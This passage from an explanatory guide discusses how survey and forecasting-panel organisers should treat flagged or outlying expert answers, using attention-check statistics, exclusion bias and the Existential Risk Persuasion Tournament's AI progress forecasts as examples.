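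How high the probability should be before organisers remove someone depends on what each mistake costs. If *K* is the harm from keeping a careless expert, *L* is the harm from losing a careful one and *p* is the probability that the expert is careless, removal is worthwhile when

*pK* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

If losing a careful expert is three times as bad as keeping a careless one, removal is justified only when *p*, the probability that the flagged expert is careless, is above 75%. In this panel, that would take two failures.

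These figures no longer hold if both checks measure the same thing. Suppose five of the 90 careful experts are an informed minority, and both checks flag anyone far from the majority. If each check flags those five and four of the other 85, it still flags 10% of the careful experts. Requiring an expert to fail both checks then flags about 5.2 careful experts instead of 0.9, including the whole informed minority. Organisers would do better to pair checks that work differently, such as an instructed-response item and a test of coherence.

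### What the panel loses

The earlier panel of twenty experts shows how much the choice between removing, down-weighting and querying a flagged expert matters. Fourteen careful experts said 5%, two informed ones said 40%, two careless ones said 50% and two saboteurs said 0%.

| Response | Mean |
|---|---|
| Keep every answer | 12.5% |
| Remove only the careless pair and the saboteurs | 9.4% |
| Give the four answers above 30% half weight | 8.9% |
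| Drop the four answers above 30% | 4.4% |

If the informed pair are right that the chance is 40%, dropping every high answer leaves the panel's mean furthest from the truth. Keeping every answer brings it closest, but only because the careless pair happened to leave their sliders at 50%. If they had left them at 0%, the mean of all twenty answers would have been 7.5%, and removing the four bad contributors would have raised it to 9.4%.

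No way of weighting these answers gets near 40%, because most of the panel lacks the information. The organisers could ask the informed pair for their reasons and share them with the others. If that moved the 14 from 5% to only 15%, the mean of the 16 honest and careful answers would be 18%.

Even people who are clearly worse than their colleagues can make an average more accurate. If ten experts have independent errors with variance σ², their mean has an error variance of σ²/10. Adding an eleventh person whose error variance is *k* times as large changes this to (10 + *k*)σ²/121, which is an improvement as long as *k* is below 2.1. For a panel of *n* experts whose errors have a correlation of *r* with each other, an outsider with independent errors improves the mean if

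*k* < (2 + 1/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With ten experts and a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 7.8, so an outsider with no consistent bias would improve the result even if their typical error were two and a half times an expert's.

When a contributor is too noisy for equal weight, a smaller weight is better than none. If the ten original experts are independent and the eleventh has four times their error variance, the mean's error variance is 0.1σ² without that person and 0.116σ² with them at equal weight. Giving them a quarter of the usual weight reduces it to 0.098σ². This gain is tiny, so organisers who can't estimate someone's reliability lose little accuracy by leaving out one noisy contributor, though they could lose much more by leaving out someone whose errors differ from everyone else's.

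### Bias from excluding people who fail

Keeping inattentive people in the data adds noise, which weakens the correlations between answers and makes researchers more likely to miss real effects (Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues, 2019). But the people who fail attention checks are rarely a random sample. *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2014) found that passing a check was correlated with politically relevant characteristics, so a survey that excludes everyone who fails ends up measuring a different population. On an expert panel, the people who fail could easily be those working in a second language or clinicians answering between patients.

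Exclusion is especially risky when something that happens before the check affects who passes it. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) identifies 59 articles and 36 dissertations in which researchers dropped people who failed a check made after the experimental treatment. It proves that this can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none, even if the same share of people fails in every group.

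A version of their proof works for an expert panel. The organisers give half the experts a reassuring briefing about some danger and the other half an alarming one, then ask each expert a comprehension question about the briefing they received. Neither briefing changes anyone's forecast. A third of the experts are worried and forecast 40%. If they receive the reassuring briefing, they skim it and fail the question. Another third are unworried and forecast 10%, and they would fail the same way if they received the alarming briefing. The remaining third also forecast 10% but read whichever briefing they receive.

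One expert in three fails in each group. Among those who pass, the mean forecast is 10% after the reassuring briefing and 25% after the alarming one. The organisers would conclude that the alarming briefing raised forecasts by 15 points, but it only changed which experts passed.

Aronow and colleagues also show how to calculate the range of effects consistent with the data for people who would pass in either group. With two groups, the organisers divide the share who failed in one group by the share who passed in the other, which here gives (1/3)/(2/3), or a half. They then calculate the second group's mean twice, once without that fraction of answers from the top and once without it from the bottom. The mean after the alarming briefing could be from 10% to 40%, while the mean after the reassuring one stays at 10%. The effect could therefore be from zero to 30 points, which is too wide a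 range to be much use.

In a 2013 survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino, Americans read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory would be 90% effective and that a conventional strike would be 90%, 70% or 45% effective. The researchers dropped anyone who then misjudged whether nuclear weapons were as effective as conventional ones, moderately more effective or much more effective.

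Aronow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,733 people and kept those who failed the check. With everyone included, support for a nuclear strike was practically the same in the 70% and 45% versions, whereas the original study had found a clear majority in favour only in the 45% version. Many of the people the original study would have dropped had considered a fall from 90% to 70% large. Arguably, they were paying attention but disagreed about what "moderately" meant.

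The 90% and 45% versions had similar failure rates, 6.4% and 7.5%. But women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first version and 63.7% in the second, so similar rates don't show that the same kinds of people are failing.

Organisers can avoid this problem by putting attention checks before any briefing, experiment or group discussion. Excluding people who fail an early check still narrows the panel to attentive people, but it doesn't distort comparisons among those who remain. A comprehension question about a briefing has to come after the briefing, so organisers should use it to correct misunderstandings and keep everyone in the comparison.

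### Trimming and selected crowds

Some policies spare organisers from judging individual experts. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest answers, works well when extreme answers are mostly mistakes. But if the most knowledgeable experts give the highest answers, it excludes those answers every time without anyone having to consider the reasons for them.

*The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) proposes selecting people instead of answers. Organisers rank judges by some sign of ability, such as the accuracy of several recent judgements, and average the estimates of the top few. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, averages of five knowledgeable judges were accurate across a wide range of settings. Averaging everyone and following the single best judge each did well in some settings and badly in others.

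Ignoring 15 people out of 20 is usually wasteful if all their errors are independent, because averaging all 20 is more accurate than averaging the best five unless the other 15 have more than five times the error variance. But if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, quality matters more than numbers, and averaging all 20 is better only when the other 15 have less than about 1.2 times the error variance of the best five.

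Selecting experts by their answers to earlier questions is fairer to an informed minority than using an outlier rule, which depends on how far each expert's current answer is from everyone else's.

### A tournament that underestimated AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and many shorter-term developments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the organisers scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

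| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Most participants expected slower progress, so anyone who had given these outcomes a high probability would have been an outlier. A 40% forecast for the Olympiad result would have had a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.95 for a 2.3% forecast.

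Restricting the panel to superforecasters would have made the AI forecasts worse. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all the scored questions, so the groups' overall records did not reveal this. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymised individual forecasts in *xpt-lib*, so anyone can test an outlier rule on them. The group forecasts suggest what a strict rule would have done. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Jacob Steinhardt (2023) reports that in the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. If the organisers had rejected any estimate above that as an error, they would have removed an expert who said 80%. By the final stage,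 around October, 80% was the domain experts' median. The record reached 69.6% by June 2023, a year before the date in the question.

The superforecasters had failed to anticipate Minerva, an AI model whose release in July 2022 raised the MATH record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. If so, knowing about one recent result separated an informed forecast from a wild guess, and an organiser could have checked that result in minutes.

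Bold forecasts did badly on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million respectively. The experts were further off on both questions, and trimming the most optimistic answers would probably have helped. Organisers therefore can't assume that outliers are usually right, or that optimistic specialists have better grounds for their forecasts than doubtful generalists.

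The tournament's organisers also could not have used accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose long-term risk forecasts to discard, because the correlations between short-term accuracy and forecasts of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Removing people as unreliable because they gave high estimates of extinction risk would need better evidence.

### What an expert's reasons can show

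The tournament also collected written reasons from each team, and Rose Hadshar summarises those about the timing of advanced AI. One team recorded that a few of its members expected it within a decade because of recent models, while others pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Another team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". A reviewer in 2022 could have seen that the minority had thought about the question, even though the reviewer couldn't have known which side was right.

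Good reasons include something another person can check. In 2022, Steinhardt thought that a median forecast of 72.5% for the following year's best MMLU score was too low. He pointed out that combining two published techniques should give about 74.2%. The eventual score was far above the range those forecasters had expected. Before the outcome was known, a reviewer could have checked his arithmetic and asked the majority for a reply.

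Some people reach a sound forecast by a poor argument. Several tournament teams cited quantum computing as a reason to expect faster AI progress, though it had little to do with the progress that followed. A well-argued forecast can also miss. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people predicted the best score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. The result was 1.13. Those who forecast 1.2 or more gave fairly detailed reasons, while some of those who forecast below 0.9 offered little more than "this was a naive guess".

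Reasons are more useful for finding misunderstandings. The same survey asked for three AI companies' combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to revenue for the whole year instead. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify.

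An outlier rule would not have helped with the revenue question. Dropping every forecast more than 50% above the median would have removed all those between $24 billion and the true figure, while keeping low answers from anyone who had misread the question. Only about a tenth of the 317 respondents gave a reason, so the organisers would have learned more from a specific follow-up, such as "What do you think annualised revenue is today?", than from an optional comment box.

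Some experts can't explain their forecasts because what they know is confidential. One tournament participant commented on Steinhardt's article that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. If they had answered, their forecast would have looked extreme, and they couldn't have defended it without breaking confidentiality. Organisers could let experts say that they have relevant information they can't share, or that they prefer to skip the question. A missing explanation would then no longer look like carelessness, though the expert's claim wouldn't prove that the forecast was sound.

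### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Query the expert | The panel is small and the organisers can reach its members | Polite experts give up a correct answer |
| Down-weight | There is a long record of the expert's reliability | The informed minority loses influence with the rest |
| Exclude one answer | The answer is impossible, or the expert confirms a mistake and doesn't correct it | The organisers' idea of "impossible" is wrong |
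| Exclude the person | There is proof of fraud, or several independent checks agree | A false positive costs the panel all of that expert's answers |
| Report results both ways | The evidence about an answer remains unclear | Readers choose the result they prefer |

A query takes little effort and is the only one of the three responses that can improve a bad answer, so it should usually come first, as it did in the 2026 survey of economists. It should tell experts that they can keep their answers, as that survey's emails did, because they may otherwise read it as a hint to change them. If the informed pair in the panel of twenty lowered their answers from 40% to 20% to seem reasonable, the mean would fall by two percentage points even though nobody had made a mistake. Organisers can reduce this pressure by querying low answers as well as high ones, and by sending the same message to a few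 randomly chosen unflagged experts.

Down-weighting suits panels such as V-Dem, where a model can estimate each person's reliability from hundreds of ratings. On a single forecast, a lower weight is mostly a compromise between keeping and removing an answer the organisers don't understand, which can be sensible when there is no time to ask the expert about it.

Excluding a forecast as impossible requires knowing the correct limit. Epoch AI found that some RE-Bench forecasts exceeded the highest possible score, which it estimated at 1.82 by averaging the limits of the seven tasks. AI Digest, which organised the survey, puts the maximum at around 2.0 in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). A forecast of 1.9 would be an error under Epoch AI's estimate but only optimistic under AI Digest's. The final result also covered only five of the seven tasks, and the maximum for those five could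 be different.

Reporting results with and without the flagged answers is most informative when the two differ. The decision hardly matters when they are nearly the same, as they were for the economists' medians, but if they are 12.5% and 4.4%, readers should know that the conclusion depends on four people. In 2014, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances recommended showing results at several levels of attention instead of dividing people into those who passed and those who failed.

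Organisers can also keep unusual forecasts until outcomes show who was right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, median forecasts for a hard coding test were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. The institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and see what they believe about other topics. It couldn't do this if it had removed the high forecasts.

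### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

The mean for the panel of twenty ranges from 4.4% to 12.5%, depending on which plausible rule the organisers apply. If they choose the rule after seeing the numbers, their own opinion can decide the result, even if they are trying to be fair. An organiser who thinks the danger is remote will find the answers of 40% and 50% suspicious and the zeros unremarkable. The organisers would then be acting much like a strategic expert, but with far more influence over the aggregate.

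A written rule should specify in advance which checks count, how many failures lead to a query, what justifies exclusion and who decides. Someone who doesn't know how each decision would change the aggregate should review the difficult cases. The reviewer will often need to see the expert's forecast to understand the reasons given for it, but doesn't need to see the panel's mean with and without that forecast.

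Unexpected problems will still come up, such as a question that half the panel has misread. Organisers can then change the rule, as long as they disclose the change and report the results under the original rule. They should also describe any filter they used. AI Digest's article says its survey had 421 respondents "after filtering the data" but doesn't explain the filter, so readers can't tell whether it removed duplicates, incomplete forms or unusual opinions.

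Publishing the original answers lets others find mistakes in the data cleaning. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its code for the tournament excluded a handful of valid forecasts because the platform had sometimes recorded the parts of one forecast a few seconds apart.

### When to filter strictly

Strict filtering is justified when false answers can far outnumber true ones and the organisers can tolerate losing careful people. In the earlier example of a survey of 1,000 people, 0.5% of the careful respondents have done something rare, and 40 careless respondents say yes half the time. The table shows the results of applying the checks from the start of this section to that survey.

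| Filter | Careful people lost | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.5% |
| Remove anyone who fails one check | 10% | 0.95% |
| Remove anyone who fails either of two checks | 19% | 0.6% |

The strictest filter removes nearly a fifth of the careful respondents but brings the estimate close to the true 0.5%. Losing them makes the estimate only about 11% less precise, which is worth accepting to remove most of an error four times the size of the true rate.

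Removing flagged experts works only if the checks are as likely to flag a careful expert who answers yes as one who answers no. An instructed-response item probably meets that condition, but a rule that removes unusual answers never does. A panel on catastrophic risk can therefore be strict about attention and identity, but it shouldn't be as strict about high probabilities, because removing careful experts with the highest estimates would make a rare danger look even less likely.

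Large unpaid or anonymous crowds also justify stricter rules, because organisers often can't contact the people they flag and have no professional record to consult. The quality of contributions may also be lower. In the tournament study, a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Losing some good contributors matters less in a crowd of thousands than on a panel where only five people know the subject.

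Organisers should exclude anyone who has clearly committed fraud, along with all their answers, including the ones that look sensible. Fake identities and duplicate accounts are the clearest cases. Asking for reasons is a weak test here, so organisers should rely on identity checks and keep the evidence in case the person appeals.
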